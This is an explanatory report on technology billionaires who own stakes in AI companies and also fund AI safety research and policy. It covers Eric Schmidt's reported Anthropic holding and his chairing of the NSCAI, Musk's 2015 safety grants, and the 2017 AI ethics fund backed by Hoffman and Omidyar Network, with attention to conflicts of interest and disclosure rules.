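# Technology billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund AI safety research and policy

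## How investors in AI firms come to fund AI safety

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, failure, or behavior its developers cannot control. Governments and AI companies fund some of this work, and private donors fund much of the rest. Several of the best-known donors are technology billionaires who own parts of the companies that build the systems under study. An investor-donor is someone who holds a financial stake in AI companies and also gives money to AI safety research or policy work.

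Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, is the best-documented example of an AI investor who funds safety research. He invested in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. That year he also finished chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise the US government. His philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, now funds AI safety research. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, had funded safety organisations for years before he invested in the same Anthropic round. Elon Musk funded an early programme of safety grants in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI. Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Pierre Omidyar of eBay contributed to an AI ethics fund in 2017.

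A stake is a share of ownership in a company. The owner may hold it directly, through an investment fund, or through a family office, a private firm that manages one family's investments (Schmidt's is Hillspire). A purchase may therefore appear only under the fund's name, which makes the holding harder to trace to the person behind it. The most serious questions concern stakes in frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their models are also the main subjects of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks, or by acting beyond human control. An investor-donor may therefore own part of a company, pay researchers who design tests for its models, and support policy groups that want governments to require those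 tests.

That arrangement is a conflict of interest, in which a private interest could sway how someone carries out a duty or makes a judgement, whether or not it does. Knowing what the person owned and what they were deciding is enough to establish one. Bias means that the judgement did lean, and the grants or findings came out differently than they otherwise would have. Showing bias takes a comparison, for instance between studies that a company sponsored and studies that it did not. Capture means that a regulator has come to serve the firms it oversees. A conflict of interest does not prove bias or capture, though the charges are easily confused. A donor with a large conflict may still fund excellent and unwelcome research, and conviction alone can bias a donor who owns no shares. A biased grant programme can lead to capture only if an agency acts on it.

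Organisations often guard against conflicts of interest without accusing anyone of bias. One example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". This is presumably because people who gain when the share price rises should not decide when safety takes priority over it. No comparable safeguard prevents a shareholder from choosing which safety research to fund.

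### Schmidt's reported holdings

Almost all public information about the size of Schmidt's stake in Anthropic comes from one Bloomberg report of 20 October 2026, which The Straits Times ran as *Eric Schmidt’s Anthropic stake set for huge windfall* (2026). Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the stake was around 1% and that Schmidt had invested tens of millions of dollars in the company's 2021 Series A, its first large sale of shares to outside investors. According to PitchBook, which collects data on private companies, Anthropic was then valued at $461 million. Schmidt and Anthropic declined to comment.

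Drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* that Cami Clark introduced Schmidt to Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, whom she later married. Schmidt visited the couple in 2018, three years before Amodei co-founded the company. The article takes its figures for Schmidt's stake from Bloomberg, so it and Bloomberg's report count as one piece of evidence about the stake's size.

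Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a data page from a trading platform for private companies' shares, separately lists Schmidt as a Series A investor, along with Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and a major funder of AI safety work. Anthropic's founders presented it as a company concerned with safety, which gave people who already worried about AI a reason to buy its shares as well as give to research. Tallinn and Moskovitz were safety donors before they invested, whereas Schmidt Sciences began its safety programme only after Schmidt had bought his shares.

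Neither Schmidt nor Anthropic has disclosed how much he invested. The Straits Times notes that it is unclear whether he has since sold any of the stake. It is also unclear whether the 1% includes anything held by Innovation Endeavors, a venture firm through which Schmidt invests and which Forge lists separately. The same Bloomberg report names Mistral AI, Reflection AI and World Labs among his other AI holdings but does not give the sizes of those stakes. Mistral, based in Paris, and Reflection, based in the United States, compete with Anthropic and have made downloadable models central to their plans. World Labs works on models of three-dimensional space.

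### Whether the prospectus had to name him

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. A listing often reveals who owns a company, but US rules do not require disclosure of a passive stake the size of Schmidt's. Item 403 of Regulation S-K, reproduced in LegalFix's *Security ownership of certain beneficial owners and management*, requires a company to list everyone it knows to own more than 5% of any class of its voting shares. The company must also list the holdings of its directors and named executive officers, according to staff guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). No account of the stake describes Schmidt as a director or named executive officer.

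The 5% test applies to each class of voting shares, which could matter here because Anthropic has several classes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Amazon and Google hold their stakes in Class N shares, which generally carry no votes. Excluding their holdings, 1% of the whole company would be about 2% of the voting stock, still below the 5% threshold.

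A different rule covers sellers. Item 507, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Selling security holders* (2012), requires a company to name each existing holder whose shares form part of the offering, with no minimum size. According to PwC's *Section 240 Item 507*, SEC staff allow one exception, which lets a company list sellers as a group if together they own less than 1% of the class. Someone who owns 1% alone would hardly fit into such a group, so the prospectus should have named Schmidt if he had sold in the offering. In any case, he could not have sold much of his stake that way. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that the offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic. That leaves at most $1.9 billion for all selling holders combined, about an eighth of what a 1% stake was worth at the offer price.

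Neither rule covers private sales before the listing, which are the larger unknown. Sales since the listing may go undisclosed too, because the ownership reports on which the SEC (2017) gives guidance also start at 5%. According to *A Guide to Corporate Ownership Structures*, managers with more than $100 million under their discretion file a list of holdings known as Form 13F. Managers file it quarterly, so the shares could appear in a filing early in 2027 if Hillspire or another firm subject to that rule holds them.

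### From $30 million to 1%

Since the sum is unknown, take $30 million as an illustration that fits "tens of millions". At a valuation of $461 million it buys

30 ÷ 461 = 6.5% of the company.

This assumes the $461 million is a post-money valuation, which includes the cash raised in the round. Forge, using Anthropic's charter documents, gives a post-money valuation of $623 million, which makes the initial share 4.8%. PitchBook's $461 million may leave out the new money. Adding the $124 million that Anthropic raised brings it to $585 million, which closes most of the gap.

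An investor who keeps the same number of shares still ends up with a smaller percentage of the company as it issues new shares to other investors and staff. This is called dilution. For a stake to fall from 6.5% to 1% this way, a drop of about 85%, the total number of shares has to grow to 6.5 times what it was.

Forge's data allow a rough check on whether that much dilution took place. Dividing each valuation by the price per share gives about 242 million shares after the Series A and about 1.64 billion after the round of May 2026. The count grew 6.8 times, so the order of magnitude is right. The Series B, the next round after the Series A, alone sold roughly a quarter of the company. At Forge's Series A price of $2.57, $30 million bought 11.7 million shares, which were 0.7% of the total by May 2026. A 1% stake would have taken about $42 million. Both sums are in the tens of millions, so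 the reported figures are consistent with Schmidt having sold nothing. They are also consistent with a bigger purchase followed by a partial sale.

The value of 1% after the listing depends on the company's market value, which news outlets reported very differently. At the first day's closing price of $97.17 a share, ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the market value at roughly $1.75 trillion, while Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, put it at $1.27 trillion.

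The $1.27 trillion and $1.75 trillion valuations use different share counts. Singh explains in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that Anthropic expected about 13.09 billion shares to be outstanding after the offering, which gives $1.27 trillion. The fully diluted count adds employees' options, stock units and other securities that may become shares. Dividing $1.75 trillion by the closing price puts that count at about 18.0 billion. Cameron reports 1.8 billion employee options and over 1.1 billion other equity awards, which account for more than half the difference. The same article gives the $1.27 trillion alongside a peak of over $2 trillion earlier that day, which is based on the larger count. This makes the fall look like more than a third, although the share price dropped only 13% from its opening level.

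| Share price | 1% of shares outstanding (13.09 billion) | 1% of the fully diluted count (about 18.0 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $97.17, close on 19 November 2026 | $12.7 billion | $17.5 billion |
| $88.91, close on 20 November 2026 | $11.6 billion | $16.0 billion |

The outstanding share count dates from 10 November, before Anthropic enlarged the offering, so the first column is perhaps 2% too low. The fully diluted column better fits Schmidt's reported 1%, because Bloomberg applied that percentage to the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, which is also fully diluted. On that basis, his stake is worth about $16 billion. This is slightly too high, because the 1% predates the new shares that Anthropic sold to the public and, in a private placement, to a group of technology companies. Those shares would reduce his stake to about 0.92%, or $14.7 billion.

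In this example, $30 million has grown roughly 500-fold. The Straits Times calculated that Anthropic would be worth more than 4,300 times its Series A valuation if it reached $2 trillion. That multiple applies to the company's valuation rather than to any early shareholder's stake, and dilution accounts for most of the difference between the two figures.

The $16 billion stake is worth about 1,600 times as much as a $10 million grant programme, the size of one that Schmidt Sciences has run for AI safety research. On 20 November alone, Anthropic's shares fell 8.5%, which took around $1.5 billion off a 1% stake, or 150 times the cost of the programme. If such grants raised Anthropic's value by even a tenth of 1%, the donor would come out ahead, so it is reasonable to ask about a connection. But Bloomberg estimates Schmidt's fortune at $57.5 billion before counting Anthropic, and a $10 million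 gift from him to an opera house would look just as small by comparison. These figures show that he has a great deal of money at stake in Anthropic, but not which kind of safety research, if any, would make him richer.

Schmidt's stake gives him little say over Anthropic. A single special share, held by the founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to the company, and the trust chooses most of the board. Any influence Schmidt has over how the world handles AI risk comes mainly through his grants and policy work.

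### What an investor could gain from safety research

An owner of AI shares may want customers, voters and legislators to believe that the technology is already safe enough. Such a donor would probably fund reassuring research and oppose strict rules. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI, found this tendency in how Anthropic addressed investors. The filing mentions existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparable, only briefly, and Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to bear costs for safety. This is one commentator's judgement of a document with strict conventions, and it concerns a company, not a donor. Still, Anthropic has warned about AI for years, and if even Anthropic softens the warning when it sells shares, the pressure to reassure is probably real.

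An investor could also gain by doing the reverse, stressing extreme risks. Fear of catastrophe can justify expensive tests and paperwork, which a large company can easily afford and a small rival may not. The result is entrenchment, a stronger market position for the firms already ahead. A donor with this aim would concentrate grants on catastrophic dangers and back compulsory testing. But rules that shielded Anthropic from newer competitors might hurt Mistral and Reflection, which Schmidt has also invested in. Nobody can work out the net effect on him without knowing the sizes of those stakes, although the one in Anthropic is very likely the largest.

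A more mundane motive is to get more businesses to adopt AI. Businesses hesitate to rely on systems that invent facts, leak data or behave unpredictably, and research that fixes these faults makes them more willing to buy. Every AI company benefits from this research, so funding it creates no conflict between an investor's stakes in different companies. Investors with this motive would probably fund technical problems with a commercial payoff, and give much less to questions such as who loses work, who ends up with power, or whether companies should build certain systems at all.

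The donor may also simply want AI to be safe. An AI disaster could harm shareholders along with everyone else, and it could wreck the industry they have invested in. The best evidence for this motive would be spending against the donor's own financial interest, such as grants to critics of companies in the donor's portfolio, studies that might keep a product off the market, or support for policies that slow the whole industry.

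Most grants could be explained by either concern for safety or financial interest. A donor might fund work that makes models more reliable to improve safety or to increase sales. A donor might fund tests of whether models can help people make biological weapons out of fear of an attack, or to make smaller rivals bear the cost of testing. Donors can also have both motives without being cynical. Someone who bought Anthropic shares because it seemed the most careful developer may sincerely believe that whatever helps Anthropic helps safety. That belief is harder for both the donor and others to notice than a plan to profit.

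The facts worth collecting about each donor are those that could help distinguish between possible motives. One is what the donor owned at the time of the gift, since a stake bought afterwards cannot explain it. Another is who chose the projects. A shareholder who picks every grant has far more room to favour the portfolio than one who leaves the decision to outsiders, although choosing the outsiders is also a kind of influence. A third is what the money paid for and what the funder excluded. Many funders list their exclusions in a request for proposals, the public call for applications. These lists deserve particular attention because they show that someone decided to rule out a whole topic, whereas a missing grant may only reflect a limited budget.

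## Elon Musk's 2015 safety grants and the 2017 AI ethics fund

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, with priority for work relevant to systems far more capable than any that then existed. Two years later Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, each put $10 million into a fund for AI ethics. That fund concentrated on harms that existing systems were already causing or might soon cause. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff treat these as the concerns of two communities. The AI ethics community mostly studies bias, accountability and transparency, while the extreme-risk community mostly studies catastrophe and human extinction. Campos and Schiff warn that many of the people involved do not fit neatly into this division.

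If AI investments led donors to focus on one kind of risk, Musk and Hoffman should have tended to focus on the same kind. The strength of this test depends on what each man owned when he donated.

### What Musk owned in January 2015

Musk had invested in at least two AI companies, London-based DeepMind and the Californian start-up Vicarious. Weiss (2014) reports in *Elon Musk* that Musk told CNBC he was not looking for a return and wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on". He gave the same reason for his DeepMind shares in a later interview, according to AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017). Outsiders cannot verify this motive, but it fits his other statements of the time. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which he advised, quoted him calling AI probably the biggest existential threat and favouring some regulatory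 oversight.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, so Musk no longer had a stake in it when he made the gift. His remaining AI interests were Vicarious and, less obviously, Tesla, which he ran and which was developing driver-assistance software. He did not then own part of a leading AI developer. He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, five months after the grant winners were announced, and it began as a nonprofit with no shares. He did not found xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic, until 2023.

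### How the competition worked

Musk gave the money to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit near Boston that Jaan Tallinn had helped found the year before. The institute ran an open competition for the grants. Its *Grants Timeline* (2015) lists a request for proposals on 22 January, deadlines of 1 March for short applications and 17 May for full ones, and the announcement of the winners on 1 July.

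The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes how the selection worked. A panel assembled by the institute screened the short applications and invited the best applicants to write full proposals. Outside experts reviewed those in confidence, and a panel of scientists then ranked them to decide who won. These rules gave Musk no part in the choice, although he set some terms. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), his contribution to this round was capped at $6 million, to be spent at $2 million a year.

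The request for proposals excluded research aimed at making AI more capable. It gave priority to work that would keep AI "robust and beneficial" even if AI came to far exceed its current abilities. Applicants could address that goal directly or work on a present-day problem whose solution might be a step towards it. The institute also wanted projects that would otherwise go unfunded, and told applicants that companies' research budgets would generally be a poor fit for the projects it wanted to fund. This suggests that the donor was not mainly interested in making AI products easier to sell.

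Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, joined late as a second funder. It added $1,186,000 because it thought $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. One of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei, sat on the review panel. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that Amodei argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed that the ten would probably not have advanced without him. Amodei, who would head Anthropic when it was founded six years later, therefore had more documented influence over individual awards than Musk did.

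Open Philanthropy also published a list of its staff's ties to applicants, which included friendships, former jobs and a shared house, but no shares in AI companies. The field was small in 2015, and the obvious worry was that people would fund their friends.

### What the winners studied

Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* put the planned awards at about $7 million, roughly the two contributions combined. The institute's later record gives $6.5 million, perhaps because some awards shrank after the announcement.

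The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a new centre for AI policy run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. The Cambridge partner was CSER, so Musk's money partly supported an organisation he advised. The connection was public, since CSER had called him its adviser in the headline of its January announcement of his gift.

Most of the other grants were small and technical. Benja Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), planned to build simple mathematical models of an AI system that would not resist its programmers' attempts to correct it. Paul Christiano proposed training AI systems to make the choices a human overseer would make, without asking the overseer each time. Thomas Dietterich wanted to develop algorithms that detect situations their designers did not foresee, and then act cautiously or ask for help. Seth Baum set out to map how people might build superintelligence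 and where governments could intervene.

The programme was less futuristic than its reputation suggests. Of the first twenty project summaries in the institute's alphabetical list, only six are mainly about machines that match or surpass human intelligence. Others deal with legal liability for autonomous systems, human control of weapons, or proofs that software in cars and aircraft will behave safely. Michael Webb of Stanford won a grant to study AI's economic effects, and Moshe Vardi received $69,000 for a summit on the future of work. None of the twenty is about discrimination by existing systems, which is the sharpest contrast with the ethics fund.

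Several of the technical projects used self-driving cars as their main example, so Tesla could conceivably have benefited from the results. But any carmaker could have used them too, since the institute preferred projects that published their work freely.

When Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme in 2017, the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers, by the institute's count. Open Philanthropy thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow and found another nine promising. It had also become more worried that some researchers were relabelling their existing work as safety research without changing it. This is one funder's judgement of a programme it had helped to pay for, but the weakness it reports is unrelated to Musk's investments.

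### The 2017 ethics fund

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund began in January 2017 with $27 million. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society hosted it. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) lists the contributions: $10 million each from Hoffman and Omidyar Network, $5 million from the Knight Foundation, which mainly supports journalism, and $1 million each from the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta.

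Donors to the 2017 fund did help choose the recipients. Hoffman, Omidyar Network and the Knight Foundation formed a governing board with the two hosts, which distributed the awards. The first round totalled $7.6 million, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*, and $5.9 million of it, or 78%, went to the two hosts. This was expected, since the donors had named the hosts as the fund's base from the start, but it left much less money open to competition than Musk's programme had.

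The hosts were to work on media and information quality, criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. One concern in all three areas was that AI might reinforce existing biases, particularly against disadvantaged groups. Seven other organisations shared the remaining $1.7 million. AI Now, in New York, would study bias and data collection in systems such as healthcare. Data & Society would study the human labour behind supposedly automatic systems. Access Now, a digital rights group, would help European authorities apply new data protection rules to algorithms. Another grant paid for a research conference on fairness and accountability in machine learning.

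When it launched, the fund also listed questions it might take up, including how engineers and entrepreneurs could continue to "innovate, create and profit" while the public interest was respected. An investor could be comfortable with that question, although it does not commit anyone to an answer that favours investors.

### Hoffman's roles before and after the gift

Hoffman had more AI interests than anyone else behind the fund, but he acquired most of them later.

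| Role | Dates | Relation to the January 2017 gift |
|---|---|---|
| Partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm | From 2009 | Before |
| Donor to OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit | December 2015 | Before |
| Director of Microsoft | March 2017 to December 2026 | Two months after |
| Investor in OpenAI's new for-profit arm, through his charitable foundation | 2019 | After |
| Director of OpenAI | By 2019, until March 2023 | After |
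| Co-founder of Inflection AI, a chatbot developer | 2022 | After |
| Investor in Anthropic | By June 2026 | Date of purchase not public |

In January 2017, Hoffman was a venture capitalist who could expect to invest in AI and who had given money to a nonprofit laboratory. He already had close links with Microsoft, which had completed its purchase of LinkedIn a month earlier, but he did not yet have the large conflict of interest that his later positions might suggest. An overlap arose in early 2018, when Greylock invested in Aurora, a self-driving company, and Hoffman joined its board while the ethics fund was paying for research on autonomous vehicles.

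Omidyar's position was simpler. His firm bought its Anthropic shares only in 2024, seven years after the gift.

### Do these cases show that ownership does not matter?

Musk and Hoffman were both technology investors with some money in AI, and both helped start OpenAI, but they chose to fund very different research. Their choices refute a strict rule that AI investors always fund work on extreme risks, or always avoid it. A tendency could easily be real and still not show up in two cases.

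Musk's and Hoffman's interests were also less similar than the comparison requires. Musk ran a car company and had a small stake in an AI start-up, while Hoffman worked for a firm whose business was finding the next large technology company. Neither was known to own part of a dominant AI developer, so their cases can hardly test the idea that investors stress the risk of catastrophe to entrench their own firms.

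A further objection is that neither programme put its donors' businesses at risk. Fallenstein's models concerned machines that nobody could yet build, and workshops on inclusive AI do not stop a product launch. If both options are harmless to a donor's investments, the choice between them reveals little about whether those investments influenced it. Access Now's work and the policy centre that Musk's money helped to create were partial exceptions. Data protection rules can be expensive for companies that rely on algorithms, and the request for proposals for the centre invited applicants to consider mandatory regulation. But the request also listed the ability to avoid "stifling desirable technology development" among the possible criteria for a good policy.

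The donors' beliefs and acquaintances probably explain more of the difference. Musk already advised CSER, and he announced his gift after a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute. Hoffman and Omidyar partnered with a journalism foundation and a centre that studies the internet and society. These choices of partner determined much of each agenda.

Giving can also come before investing, as it did for Tallinn and Moskovitz with Anthropic. Campos and Schiff describe an earlier case, in which MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's main donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. If Musk's account of his own DeepMind investment is true, he too was worried about AI before he invested. In cases like these, owning AI shares would be correlated with funding work on extreme risk even if the shares had no effect on the grants.

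### Their holdings and giving in 2026

All three donors now have a stake in at least one frontier developer. Musk controls SpaceX, which now includes xAI, so he has far more to gain or lose from AI policy than he did in 2015. Much less is publicly known about his current giving to safety research than about the 2015 programme.

*Reid Hoffman says SpaceX is 'not an AI company'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hoffman is an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that he called xAI, which competes with both, a "complete train wreck". The sizes of his stakes are not public. He leaves Microsoft's board in December 2026, according to *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft perd un acteur central de sa stratégie IA* (Servan, 2026) reports that he wants more time for his AI drug-discovery start-up. In September he became an advisory partner at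 Mosaic Ventures, where he will help European AI founders find staff and capital, according to *Reid Hoffman joins Mosaic Ventures as an advisory partner* (Dina, 2026). Recent coverage of Hoffman is mostly about such ventures, and his current AI grants are harder to trace.

Omidyar Network has disclosed more. It and the Ford and Nathan Cummings foundations bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Omidyar Network (2024) gave the number of shares as just under 50,000, whereas ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reported just under 250,000. The figures are consistent if the smaller one counts only Omidyar Network's shares and the larger one counts all three buyers', since Omidyar Network paid $1.5 million of the combined $7.5 million, which gives a price of about $30 a share in both cases.

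The firm said it hoped that investors who shared Anthropic's mission would help to protect the company's safety priorities. Its 50,000 or so shares, about 0.003% of the company, are too few to give it much influence through votes. But the purchase has probably been very profitable. If the firm has kept all its shares, they would be worth about $45 million at the price on 20 November. That is 30 times what it paid and more than four times its gift to the ethics fund, though only about a three-hundredth of Schmidt's reported stake.

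Omidyar Network has since narrowed its mission to AI and built a $30 million portfolio of investments in generative AI, according to Fine Day Radio. It also supports the United Nations' AI panel. Its new head, the civil rights lawyer Michele Jawando, argues that a small group of companies should not set the limits for such powerful tools. That argument applies to Anthropic, among others, so Omidyar Network, as both an investor and a donor, is publicly opposing a concentration of power that could raise the value of its own shares.

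## Eric Schmidt and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Musk, Hoffman and Omidyar Network gave away private money, and no law required them to disclose their AI shares or stay out of the funding decisions. Eric Schmidt also held a public office from 2019 to 2021, as chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. Federal ethics law applied to him in that role, and he kept investing in AI while he held it.

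### What Congress asked for

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in section 1051 of its annual defence act, which Donald Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The Secretaries of Defense and Commerce and the senior members of six congressional committees appointed its 15 commissioners. The president objected in *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* (Trump, 2018) that members of Congress would choose 12 of the 15. The law placed the commission in the executive branch, but Trump said his administration would treat it as a separate body.

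The law required the commissioners to consider how to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. The *Preface* to NSCAI's final report lists the subjects they had to cover, including competitiveness, research investment, the workforce, the risks of military use, and ethics. Congress had therefore already decided that it wanted more AI, so a panel without investors would probably have recommended more spending too.

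The commission was due to close on 1 October 2020, but it lasted a year longer. It approved its final report on 1 March 2021 and spent its remaining months pressing the government to carry out its recommendations.

Four commissioners besides Schmidt held senior jobs at companies that sell AI or the computing it runs on: Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Andrew Moore headed AI at Google Cloud, and Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research laboratories. Gilman Louie was a venture capitalist, and Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. According to Inside Defense, Darby got the seat after Senator Mark Warner withdrew an earlier choice, Senator Martin Heinrich.

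The other commissioners came mostly from research and government. They included Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary who served as vice chair; Mignon Clyburn, a former communications regulator; and Steve Chien, who led an AI group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

### The ethics rules for members

Schmidt was a "special government employee", according to *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project. This status lets people advise the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their outside jobs. In *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025*, Warren and Stansbury (2025) count roughly 40,000 such employees, about 97% of them on advisory committees.

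Members first had to report their finances. According to Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure by Federal Officials and Publication of Disclosure Reports*, senior permanent officials publicly report their shares, property, income and gifts, while special government employees generally file a confidential report. DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *An Ethics Guide for Special Government Employees, Including Consultants and Experts* (2024) lists some rare exceptions, such as when the law creating a post requires a public report. Section 1051 evidently contains no such requirement.

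An ethics official then checks the form for conflicts of interest. The guide came after the commission, but the criminal statute it explains was already in force. That statute bars advisers from taking part personally and substantially in any "particular matter" in which they have a financial interest. An adviser's interests include those of a spouse, minor children and any organisation the adviser serves as a director or trustee. Advisers with a conflict must stand aside unless an exemption applies or the government grants a waiver, which it rarely does.

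The exemption for small shareholdings only goes up to $15,000, so in the guide's example, an adviser who owns $16,000 of stock in a company may not evaluate that company's contract.

The term "particular matter" is much less restrictive, however. It includes contracts, but federal ethics regulations exclude broad policy options that affect a large and diverse group of people. Someone with tens of millions of dollars in AI companies could therefore lawfully advise the government to spend $40 billion on AI research. Subsidies for a single industry, such as chipmaking, are more likely to count as a particular matter, because the regulations can cover policies aimed at one identifiable class of companies.

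Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11 of the final report because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Chapter 2 dealt with the military's digital infrastructure and chapter 11 with federal support for AI innovation. Google and Microsoft both sell cloud computing, as do Jassy's and Catz's companies, but VentureBeat mentions no abstention by Jassy, Catz or Schmidt.

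### What the records lawsuit won

The commission held its first five full meetings, from March 2019 to January 2020, behind closed doors. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, requested the commission's records and access to its meetings, then sued the commission, the Defense Department and Schmidt in September 2019.

The government argued that the Freedom of Information Act did not apply to the commission. Judge McFadden rejected that argument in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), holding that the commission was a federal agency and refusing to dismiss the records claims. In June 2020, McFadden ruled that the commission also had to obey the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory panels to announce their meetings and open them to the public.

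Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020) attributes the second ruling to the fact that the members were not federal employees. This is consistent with the ethics rules because conflict-of-interest law covers temporary advisers, while the open-meetings law exempts only panels made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal staff.

The commission streamed its first public meeting on 20 July 2020. Schmidt opened it by praising transparency, and the members unanimously approved 35 recommendations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). By its final report, the commission had held five public sessions and released more than 2,500 pages. Schmidt, Work, Clyburn and Louie then told Congress in their *Joint Written Testimony* (2021) that they had "operated in a transparent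 manner" over the past two years, although this was not true of the first year.

The documents EPIC obtained included working-group papers, emails from Schmidt and other commissioners, and staff correspondence about a footnote that sharply criticised Europe's data protection law. EPIC (2021) announced a settlement that July.

The lawsuit did not reveal what Schmidt owned. Records released in November 2020 showed only that he had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure. According to *Playing Both Sides*, an article for EPIC (Winters, 2022), the government withheld all 38 pages, and the form was far longer than those of the other commissioners. Its length suggests a complicated fortune but does not show how much of it was in AI. Officials could compare his holdings with the commission's advice, but the public, and apparently Congress, had to trust the officials' judgment.

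### What he bought while chairing

CNBC reported in October 2022, a year after the commission closed, that Schmidt had invested in AI companies while he led it. CNBC found no sign that he had broken a rule, but ethics experts criticised the arrangement. The law let him give broad policy advice despite his investments, but he still had a conflict of interest.

The purchases that outsiders can date, at least roughly, overlap substantially with his time as chair.

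| Investment | Date | Relation to the commission |
|---|---|---|
| Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military | Early investor in a company founded in 2019 | Probably during |
| Gaoling Feeder, a fund linked to the Chinese firm Hillhouse Capital (bought by a Schmidt foundation) | 2019 | During |
| Anthropic | Series A round, May 2021 | During, but after the final report |
| Abacus.AI, which sells AI tools to businesses | By April 2022 | Unclear |
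| SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company | Became independent of Alphabet in March 2022 | After |

This list is far from complete. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, which summarises another outlet's reporting, counts at least 57 AI investments by Schmidt's venture funds and others in which he had a stake. That total is not limited to his years as chair, and he may not have chosen those made by funds that other people managed.

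Of Schmidt's investments, Rebellion Defense raises the most concern about a conflict of interest. The company won several government contracts, according to Winters, and the commission Schmidt chaired was urging the Pentagon to adopt AI much faster. Anthropic is now worth far more, but Schmidt invested in it about two months after the commissioners approved their report. His Anthropic shares could have influenced the recommendations only if he was already planning to buy them, and there is no evidence of that. He did hold them during the commission's final months, when it was promoting its proposals to Congress and the administration.

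### The Chinese fund and the Beijing trip

In 2019 the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, a nonprofit the couple controls, put nearly $17 million into Gaoling Feeder, a fund that collects money from investors and passes it to a larger fund run by Hillhouse. The Tech Transparency Project found the investment in the nonprofit's public tax filings. If Schmidt had invested personally, the investment would have appeared only in his confidential form, if anywhere.

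The watchdog says the larger fund's holdings included Alibaba and Baidu, two Chinese internet companies that develop AI. A Hillhouse spokesperson disputed the description, telling Quartz that the money went into a global portfolio of publicly traded shares that had never had exposure to "any pure AI companies". Hillhouse may not count Alibaba and Baidu as "pure" AI companies because they are also in shopping and search. The watchdog also points out that Hillhouse led an investment in Yitu, which makes facial recognition software for Chinese police. That is relevant to what kind of firm Schmidt's nonprofit was dealing with, but Yitu was a private start-up, so a portfolio of publicly traded shares is unlikely to have included it.

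Schmidt, the commission's chair, was warning at the time that China used AI for repression. In their final report, the commissioners called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" while discussing competition with China. Readers would have benefited from knowing that Schmidt's nonprofit had money invested with the firm.

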